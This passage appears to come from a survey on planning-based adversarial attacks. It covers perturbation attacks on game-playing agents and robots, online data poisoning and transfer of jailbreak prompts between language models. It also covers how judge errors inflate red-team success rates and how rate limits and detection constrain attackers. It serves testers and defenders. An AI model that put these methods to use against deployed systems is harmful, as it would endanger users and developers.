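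1. It draws 2,000 random sequences of $H$ moves, and a video prediction model predicts the screen at the end of each.
2. It keeps the 400 sequences whose final screens are closest to the chosen one in Euclidean distance, and draws new sequences that resemble them. This is the cross-entropy method, and the planner runs it for five rounds.
3. It takes the first move of the best sequence and uses Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack to find a tiny change to the picture that makes the player choose that move.
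4. The player moves, the game shows a new screen, and the planner starts again.

The planner examines about 10,000 predicted futures for each real move. The prediction model learns about the game without any information about the player, but the third step requires the player's network. The attack therefore needs white-box access to the target and learns a model only of the environment.

Lin and colleagues tested players trained with DQN and A3C on five games. To choose a goal, they stopped a game at one of ten points, made $H$ random moves, with $H$ ranging from 1 to 120, saved the resulting screen and restored the game. When the goal was fewer than 40 moves away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the games. It did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where several enemies behave randomly. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to less accurate predictions.

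The experiments on the enchanting attack had no baseline, so it is unclear how often the agent would have come close to the goal unaided. Some goals may have been near the starting point, because random moves often cancel out. The distance measure also compares pixels, so two screens can match closely even when a small but decisive object, such as a ball, is in the wrong place. Because the targets were Atari-playing agents from 2017, the result is best seen as an early demonstration that an attacker can plan with predicted images.

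The paper's other tactic needs no predictions, because it attacks only when the player strongly prefers its best move to its worst, for instance when the ball in Pong is about to reach the paddle. Attacking a quarter of the frames this way lowered scores as much as attacking every frame, the method Huang and colleagues had used earlier that year. An attacker can therefore sometimes decide when to attack from the target's preferences alone.

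### Pushing simulated robots towards failure

A simulated robot is easier to predict than a screen, because its state is a fairly short list of positions and speeds. Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, proposed an attack on such robots in which the attacker first learns a dynamics model, then uses it to find disturbances that lead towards an unsafe state. In tests on a fish, a walker, a humanoid and a cart balancing a pole, they found this attack much more effective and efficient than attacks without a model.

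Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, extended the idea to teams of agents, with Weng among the researchers. At each moment $t$, the attacker looks for the small change $\Delta s$ in the agents' perceptions that solves

$$\min_{\Delta s}\; d\big(f(s_t,\, \pi(s_t + \Delta s)),\; s_{\text{fail}}\big) \quad \text{such that } \lVert \Delta s^i \rVert \le \varepsilon \text{ for each attacked agent } i.$$

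Here $s_t$ is the true state of the whole team, $\pi$ is the agents' policy, $f$ is the learned dynamics model, $s_{\text{fail}}$ is a state in which the team does badly, and $d$ measures distance. The agents that the attacker doesn't attack see the true state. The dynamics model also takes the true state as input, since a false perception doesn't move the robot by itself. To find a failure state without expert knowledge, the attacker can search the recordings for the transition with the lowest reward and use the state it led to.

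This attack plans one step ahead and replans at every step. It outperformed the attacks without a dynamics model in every environment tested, cutting the team's reward by a factor of up to eight or nine. On a simulated ant-like robot, a crude dynamics model trained for one pass over 200,000 samples was about as effective as one trained for 100 passes over a million, probably because errors can't accumulate over a one-step forecast. The attacker had the agents' actual policies, so the experiments involved no error from a surrogate policy.

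Planning more steps ahead may not make these attacks much stronger. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) includes a small experiment with an attack that uses a learned dynamics model to predict three steps ahead and tries to push the robot as far as possible from its predicted path. The attack was about as strong as MAD, a one-step attack that tries to change the target's action as much as possible. However, the targets had been trained to resist attacks, and the paper describes the results as preliminary and the dynamics model as still needing tuning.

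These attacks predict the outcome of an action but, like other gradient methods, don't compare several possible futures, so they count as planning only in a weak sense.

### Steering a learner through its training data

Attack planners rarely deal with poisoning, but a target that learns continuously is vulnerable to it. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) treats such a target as a system that an attacker can steer. Training examples arrive one at a time, and the attacker can alter each one before the target learns from it.

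The state consists of the target's current parameters $\theta_t$ and the incoming example $z_t$. The attacker's action is the altered example $a_t$, after which the target updates itself by its learning rule, $\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, a_t)$. Each step costs the attacker

$$g = \lambda\, g_{\text{nef}} + g_{\text{per}},$$

where $g_{\text{nef}}$ measures how far the target is from what the attacker wants, $g_{\text{per}}$ measures how much the attacker has changed the example, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The objective is to minimize the discounted sum of these costs.

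The attacker knows the learning rule and sees the parameters, but doesn't know which examples will arrive. It therefore simulates the next $h$ examples by sampling from those it has already seen, calculates the best alterations for all of them, submits only the first altered example and then replans.

In a synthetic test, the target was a clustering program that tracks the centres of two groups of numbers. The true centres were at −1 and +1, and the program's estimates started at −2 and +2. The attacker wanted to drive the estimates to −3 and +3. The planner looked 100 steps ahead in a run of 500.

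| Attacker | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 3,643 |
| Minimizes the cost of the current step | 3,372 |
| Replans at every step, looking 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Follows a policy trained beforehand | 1,267 |
| Knows all future examples | 1,256 |

A simplified calculation with one centre shows why the greedy attacker fails. Suppose the centre is at −2, the next example is −1, the learning rate is 0.01 and $\lambda = 10$, as in the test. Left alone, the example moves the centre to −1.99. If the attacker shifts the example by $d$ in the other direction, the cost of this step is

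$$10\,(1.01 - 0.01d)^2 + d^2,$$

which is lowest at $d \approx 0.1$. The centre then ends up at −1.991, so the attacker has undone only a tenth of the movement. A larger shift costs more now but lowers the cost of every later step, and only a planner that counts those later steps has a reason to pay for it.

Zhang and colleagues then ran ten tasks with real data, five on clustering and five on logistic regression. In seven tasks the planner looked 80 steps ahead and matched the attacker who knew the future. Because the planner solves a new problem at every step, they had to reduce the horizon to 20 steps in the other three tasks to keep each run within 24 hours, and there it did worse than the policy trained beforehand.

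A greedy attacker is a planner with a horizon of one, so the comparison changes only how far the attacker looks ahead. Few experiments on attack planning isolate this so cleanly. The clustering results are more convincing than those for logistic regression. In the cost formula for logistic regression, $g_{\text{nef}}$ depends on the parameters before the update, which the current example can't affect. Taken literally, the formula means a greedy attacker does best by changing nothing, so it should be expected to fail there.

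There is also a guarantee. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total difference between the true distribution of examples and the attacker's estimate of it, from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they don't overlap. If the attacker finds the best policy for the estimated distribution, the extra cost it incurs on the true one is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost of a step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this is $9{,}900\, C_{\max}\, \varepsilon$. But the whole discounted sum can't exceed $100\, C_{\max}$, so the bound is only informative when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01. For a stream drawn from 200 different examples, the version of the bound that counts observations requires about 2.8 million of them to reach that point with 95% confidence. In the tests on real data, the attackers started with 1,000. The planner therefore did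 far better than the theory promises, and the theory doesn't cover its limited horizon anyway.

These experiments used small, simple learners, with at most 30 features per example, and an attacker who knew the learning rule exactly. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) weakens that last assumption for agents that learn by trial and error. The attacker can change the agent's actions and assumes only that the agent's regret, the total reward lost by not following the best policy from the start, grows more slowly than time. The average loss per step then shrinks towards zero, so an attacker who makes the desired policy look best can rely on any such learner to adopt it, whatever its update rule.

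### From recordings to a real robot

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of whether such attacks work outside the attacker's own models. The attacker has only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and, in the simulated tests, its own environment in which to practise the same task. It has no access to the target's network and never queries it.

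The attacker alternates between training a new agent on the task and training a scoring function to distinguish the states this agent visits from those in the recordings. The function gives high scores to states that a safe controller seems to avoid, and the agent learns to avoid them too. The trained agent serves as the surrogate, having learned the same task as the target under what appear to be the same rules, rather than copying the target's answers. The attacker also learns a dynamics model from the recordings.

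During the attack, the attacker passes a slightly altered observation to the surrogate, predicts the next state from the surrogate's action and scores that state. The attacker improves the alteration over 25 gradient steps, sends the altered observation to the real controller and repeats the process with the next observation. As in the attack by Pham and colleagues, the attacker predicts one step ahead.

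Fan and colleagues tested the attack on five simulated tasks, each with three limits on the size of the alteration. The attack caused more safety violations than random alterations in 12 of the 15 combinations. In seven of those, it also beat two attacks that could use the target's own estimates of reward and safety. In a driving task, the number of speeding steps per episode rose from almost none to about 12, while the reward stayed within 4% of normal, so a tester who looked only at the reward would have missed the problem.

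They then attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. A segment lasted up to 300 steps and ended early if the robot left the track. The cost in the table is the share of the 300 steps in which the robot broke a speed or turning limit or had already left the track.

| Attack | What the attacker used | Left the track | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random alterations | – | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
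| Largest change of action | surrogate | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Largest change of policy | surrogate | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| Highest score for the predicted state | surrogate | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Largest change of action | target's own network | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Highest score for the predicted state | target's own network | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

Attacks worked out on the attacker's own models therefore succeeded on a real controller. In the table, an attack that only tried to change the action lost 49 percentage points when it had to rely on the surrogate, whereas the attack based on predicted states lost 17, a difference that could be chance with so few runs. Perhaps two controllers can differ in the exact action they choose and still be vulnerable to being pushed in the same harmful direction. Fan and colleagues altered the numbers that encode the camera image inside the system and didn't try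 to fool the camera itself.

The recordings can come from a controller other than the target. When the researchers used recordings from a different safe controller for the same task, the median ratio of the resulting cost to the original was 1.03. In one task, the target's own recordings were useless to the attacker, but using another controller's recordings raised the cost from 4.9 to 102.4.

More accurate predictions did not reliably produce stronger attacks. One defence added noise or random behaviour to the recordings, which made the errors of the surrogate and the dynamics model up to 100 times larger. The attack grew weaker on one task, varied on a second and often grew stronger on the third. Training the controller to act similarly on similar observations worked better as a defence. One version cut the cost on a circling task from 96.8 to 0.8, but this family of defences can also make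 the controller worse at its normal task.

### One language model as a model of another

An attacker who can't experiment freely on a chatbot can plan against a different language model and hope that the two respond alike, as Moss did with Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5. *Red-TTT* (2026) tested how well prompts adapted to one target during an attack work on another, using 200 harmful behaviours. It replayed the prompts unchanged, so the attacker couldn't replan after the second model replied. Success depended heavily on the pair of models. Prompts developed against Llama-3-8B succeeded on 29% of the behaviours with GPT-4.1-mini, but on only 7.5% with gpt-oss-20b. Prompts developed against gpt-oss-20b succeeded on 25.5% with GPT-4.1-mini.

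A learned preference for certain kinds of attack may transfer from one model to another more easily than a particular prompt does. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), a bandit method learned which instructions to combine against one model. Without retraining, it outperformed random combinations on a different model.

Some testers build a simulation of one system instead. In an experiment with *GPT-Red*, the attacking model received a description of a deployed agent called Vendy and a simulation in which it could refine its attack before trying it on the production system. The attacker lacked full information about Vendy's underlying model and surrounding software, so the simulation could differ from the real agent in both. A tester could measure that difference by running the same attacks on the simulation and the real agent and counting how often the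 outcomes agree.

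## What limits attack planners

Even with a perfect model of the target, a planner can examine only a small part of most search spaces. How testers measure and compare attacks also limits what they can conclude from a search, and a deployed system adds obstacles that a test may leave out.

### The number of sequences

With eight possible actions at each of 12 turns, an attacker has $8^{12}$, or about 69 billion, sequences to choose from. At one second each, testing them all would take about 2,200 years.

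If the order of the actions doesn't matter, as in the toy Twitter example, these sequences produce at most 50,388 different inputs, which a program could test in 14 hours at the same speed. This reduction is rarely possible in conversations, where order usually matters.

A planning problem can have a large number of possible action sequences and still be easy if an algorithm can skip nearly all of them. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that, for problems described by facts and actions, as in PDDL, deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This puts planning among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem's description. Most computer scientists expect every algorithm for such problems to need exponential time on some instances, though nobody has proved it.

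One limit is that plans can be extremely long, since even the shortest may pass through a large share of the possible states. A program can search for such a plan with little memory by trying every state as the halfway point, then splitting each half the same way. For a plan of a billion steps, it needs to store only about 30 states at a time, but it takes an enormous amount of time to run.

Bylander's result holds even if every action has at most two preconditions, each requiring a fact to be true, and at most two effects, so a planning problem can be hard even when each action looks simple. All five actions in the mail-service example meet these limits.

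Planning becomes much easier if no action makes a fact false and preconditions only require facts to be true. An algorithm can then find a plan, or show that none exists, in polynomial time, so planners can quickly compute heuristics that ignore the facts that actions make false. But finding the shortest plan is still NP-complete, even with one precondition and one effect per action. (NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.) A single intermediate fact may help with several goals, and the planner has to choose the smallest set of such facts.

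Neural networks also make planning difficult, even when the attack takes only one step. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For example, the permitted inputs could be slightly altered versions of an image, and the permitted outputs wrong answers.

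The networks in their proof use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once we know which units pass numbers on, the network is linear, and linear programming can settle the question quickly. But $k$ units can have up to $2^k$ combinations of passing and blocking, which is about a million for 20 units and more than $10^{90}$ for 300.

The number of input dimensions causes a similar problem in the grid search by Wu and colleagues. Halving the grid step for a 784-pixel MNIST image multiplies the number of grid points by roughly $2^{784}$.

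### Why hard worst cases can have easy instances

All these results concern the worst case. Sälzer and Lange prove that reachability is hard by building networks that encode logical puzzles, and there is no particular reason to expect a network trained to recognise digits to resemble them. Attacks are also easy to find when there are many of them. If one permitted change in a thousand fools the target, 5,000 random attempts have a more than 99% chance of finding one, however large the network is.

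Planning benchmarks also show that typical instances can be much easier than the worst case. *How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2007) discusses Gripper, a problem in which a two-armed robot carries balls from one room to another. FF, the planner on which METRIC-FF is based, solved all 20 standard tasks in a few milliseconds, but it didn't have to find the shortest plans. Of the planners that did, two of the best could solve no more than eight of the tasks.

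A better heuristic may not close that gap. Helmert and Röger prove that A* can need to expand exponentially many states even if its heuristic is never wrong by more than a small constant. In the Gripper problem with 16 balls, the shortest plan has 47 steps. If the heuristic is one step too low everywhere, A* has to expand at least 5,046,269 states, about half of the total, and if it is three steps too low, nearly all of them.

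The difficulty comes from the many orders in which the robot can carry the balls. A transformation graph has the same problem when the lowest-cost attack consists of $k$ independent edits with a cost of 1 each. The edits can be applied in any order, so each of their $2^k$ subsets produces an input that the search can reach. If the heuristic is always 1 too low, every input with edits still to make has a score of $c^* - 1$, and A* has to expand all $2^k - 1$ of them before it can confirm the minimum cost. For 12 edits this is 4,095 inputs, and for 30 it is more than a billion.

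Helmert and Röger recommend changing other parts of the planner, for example by removing symmetries, instead of refining the heuristic. The problem hardly arises for short attacks, such as those on the Twitter-bot detector, which needed 2.2 changes on average. It matters more to a tester who wants to prove that a long attack is optimal. If any attack will do, the tester can use a faster search without that guarantee.

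### Selecting the judge's mistakes

A search through conversations usually reports the highest score that any reply received. In *Value Probes*, this is the highest of 96 scores. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among 96 harmless replies is

$$1 - 0.99^{96} \approx 0.62.$$

Suppose a target shows the unwanted behaviour in 10 of 100 audits, and the judge recognises all ten. The other 90 audits will produce about 56 false alarms, so the tester will report a success rate of about 66% when the true rate is 10%.

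Graded scores have the same problem. If all 96 replies deserve the same score and the judge's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.25 too high on average. With 24 replies, it would be about 0.2 too high. A method that produces 96 replies therefore gains about 0.05 over one that produces 24 from noise alone.

In practice the judge's mistakes aren't independent. The judge in *Value Probes* reads the whole conversation so far, so successive scores on a branch are based on much of the same text. If the 96 scores were equivalent to only ten independent ones, the chance of a false alarm would be about 10%. But a search guided by a judge steers towards replies that the judge tends to overrate, so a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary replies can be too low for the replies the search finds.

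False alarms matter most when the target is robust. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones. If half the replies are harmful, about 95% of the flagged replies are harmful. If only one reply in a hundred is harmful, the figure falls to about 15%. A judge that worked well on a weak target may therefore be unreliable on a robust one.

Judges tested in 2025 had error rates well above 1%. GPT-4o was wrong in about 11% of the cases that Yan and colleagues checked. Horal and colleagues compared two judges, which were wrong in 12% and 37% of the cases they flagged. DialTree's reward classifier flagged 27% of harmless requests on one benchmark.

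These percentages measure different things, and only the last is a false-alarm rate that fits the formula above. If that rate also applied to replies, five harmless replies would produce at least one false alarm 79% of the time. *Value Probes* reports neither an error rate for its judge nor a comparison with human ratings. Its judge scores how strongly replies "exhibit or move toward" a behaviour, so a middling score doesn't necessarily mean the target showed the behaviour.

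The best remedy is to rescore the reported successes with a judge that the search did not use. In the example, a second judge with a 1% false-alarm rate and independent mistakes would probably leave at most one of the 56 false successes. If it shared half of the first judge's mistakes, about 28 would remain. Running the same judge several times and taking the median score reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

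*Value Probes* also recommends having the judge score the scenario with all of the target's replies removed. A high score must then be due to the scenario itself, since there is no target behavior to judge.

People should check the reported successes as well as a random sample of replies. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the judge would wrongly flag about one in 100 random harmless replies, but most of the 66 successes reported in the example are false. If people check 60 randomly chosen successes and confirm them all, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the reported successes are false. They should also check a sample of low-scoring replies, because a judge that misses harmful replies makes the target look safer than it is.

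### Comparing attackers on equal terms

An attack planner may outperform a baseline only because it uses more resources. Counting only calls to the target doesn't rule this out, because methods also use resources elsewhere.

| Cost left out of the comparison | Methods that gain an advantage |
|---|---|
| Calls to the attacker's language model | those that write many messages and discard most before sending them |
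| Calls to a judge during the search | those that use a judge to rank branches |
| Training | trained attackers and searches with learned guidance |
| Trial runs to choose settings | those whose designers tuned them more carefully |

*Value Probes* counts each Petri audit only up to the point where it had used as many tokens as the corresponding beam search. It measures the auditor's and target's tokens separately and uses the later of the two cut-off points, which favours Petri. The comparison leaves out the tokens used by the judge calls that ranked branches and by the audits that trained the probes.

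Whether training a value probe saves judge calls overall depends on how often the tester uses it. For example, if training takes 100 audits with 96 judged replies each, it uses 9,600 judge calls. If the probe then saves 288 calls per audit, it will have saved more calls than training used after 34 audits. This calculation treats all judge calls as equal and leaves out the work of generating the training conversations. Each probe is for one behaviour, so all 34 audits have to look for the same one.

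Comparing attacks at equal budgets doesn't show which part of a planner helped. To find out, the tester also needs baselines such as a search that ranks branches by their immediate scores and the random-choice beam search in *Value Probes*, which kept most of the improvement over Petri.

The query budget can change which attacker looks better. Suppose a trained attacker succeeds on half of all requests with its first query, but gains nothing from further queries because it repeats the same approach. Another attacker has a 5% chance of success on each query, independent of the others. The second attacker overtakes the first after 14 queries and reaches 64% after 20. A single success rate at a fixed budget would hide this, so testers should report how success changes as the budget grows.

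Search, gradient-based attacks, trained attackers and people are hard to compare on equal budgets because gradient steps, messages and hours of work have no common unit except time or money. The available comparisons support only narrow conclusions. Moss showed the benefit of adding a tree to a gradient method only on an imitation of the target, and DialTree's trained attacker beat X-Teaming by less when each had five attempts instead of one.

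The evidence on human attackers is weaker still. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual testing as slow, expensive and inconsistent. It also cites a study of tests on 100 generative AI products, which found that automation increased coverage but human oversight remained indispensable. Neither point shows whether human or automated attackers find more weaknesses for the same money.

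### What success and failure prove

A tester can confirm an attack on an ordinary classifier by running it. Sälzer and Lange show that if a network of the kind they study has an input that meets the stated conditions, it has one short enough to write down and check in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether every network without such an input has a comparably short proof of safety, and most complexity theorists doubt it.

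What a tester can conclude from a search therefore depends on both the algorithm and the outcome.

| Outcome | What follows |
|---|---|
| Any search finds an attack | The minimal adversarial cost is at most the cost of that attack |
| A* with an admissible heuristic finds an attack | No attack in the graph costs less |
| A* with an admissible heuristic stops early | No attack in the graph costs less than the lowest score on the open list |
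| An exhaustive search finds nothing | The graph contains no attack |
| Beam search or an unfinished Monte Carlo tree search finds nothing | An attack may still exist at any cost not ruled out by other means |

Even an exhaustive search covers only the actions and starting inputs that the tester included. For example, the bounds by Wu and colleagues each apply to a single image. Averaging them over many test images gives an estimate of the network's general robustness, but doesn't guarantee that the network is safe near an untested image.

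A failed search can still provide statistical evidence. If 3,000 sequences drawn at random all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of sequences succeed. But if there are 69 billion equally likely sequences, almost 69 million could still succeed, and an attacker would look for those deliberately.

To judge what a planner's failure means, the tester needs to know how often it finds weaknesses that exist. Suppose the tester initially gives a target a 50% chance of having a certain weakness, and the planner would find it 80% of the time. After a failed search, the probability of the weakness falls to

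$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5} \approx 17\%.$$

Researchers can estimate a planner's detection rate by planting weaknesses and counting how many it finds. *Value Probes* proposes a similar test as future work, using models with known, implanted objectives. The estimate will be too high if planted weaknesses are easier to find than natural ones.

A successful search shows a weakness only under the stated actions and access. Finding an attack can require more access than carrying it out. A planner with a value probe has to read the target's activations, but the conversation it finds is made of ordinary messages that an outsider could send. By contrast, the attacks on Atari players and robots require the attacker to alter what the target perceives while it is running. A tester should therefore state separately what access is needed to find the attack and to carry it out.

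An attack that requires unrealistic access can still be useful to a developer because it shows what could happen if another safeguard failed, though not how likely an outsider is to cause that failure.

### Limits set by deployment

A deployed service may limit how many messages an attacker can send. At 20 messages an hour, the 96 messages of the beam search in *Value Probes* would take almost five hours. If the attacker can't return to an earlier point in a conversation, he has to start new conversations and repeat the earlier messages. Even if he continues an existing conversation whenever possible, he needs 360 messages, which take 18 hours.

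An attacker can avoid much of this delay by searching against a different model or training an attacker model beforehand, as DialTree does, and then sending only a few messages to the real service. Rate limits therefore hinder searches on the service itself more than attacks prepared in advance, although prepared attacks may not work as well on the real target.

Randomness in the target's replies makes a search less reliable. When an attacker repeats the earlier messages, the target may answer differently, and the next message may no longer fit. A planner that tries each of two branches once will also often keep the worse one, because it takes many trials to tell which is better. Distinguishing success rates of 20% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power takes about 290 independent trials of each branch.

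Randomness can also make a rare failure look like a reliable attack. If each of 96 replies independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply is again 62%, this time without any mistake by the judge. The message that produced it would work only 1% of the time if repeated. Testers should replay each attack and report how often it works. Srivastava and colleagues warn that success rates vary between sessions and recommend repeated runs.

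An attack with a low replay rate can still be dangerous. An attacker who can make 100 attempts with an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success. The danger depends on how many attempts the service allows and whether it detects them.

Services may also react to an attack, for example by closing the attacker's account. If each message independently carries a 2% risk of this, the attacker has about an 86% chance of losing the account within 96 messages. A planner could add a penalty for this risk to each action, as Boddy and colleagues did when they let the analyst limit the risk of detection. It would then select shorter or less conspicuous plans, if the estimated risks were accurate.

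The target can change between the test and the attack. Srivastava and colleagues recommend repeating tests when developers make structural changes to an application. Replaying old attacks is a quick first check, but if they fail, the tester knows only that those attacks no longer work. An attacker could still find others, so the tester has to run a new search too.

A planner will miss weaknesses that its available actions can't expose. For example, a planner that writes only in English will miss attacks that work only in another language, however long it searches. Srivastava and colleagues describe JailBench, a Chinese-language set of tests that exposed weaknesses missed by tests designed mainly for English.

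Testers can add languages, file types or accounts to the planner's list of actions, but each addition makes the search larger. Going from eight actions per turn to 16 multiplies the number of 12-turn sequences by 4,096. With the same budget, the planner examines a much smaller share of them and may miss attacks it would have found with the shorter list.
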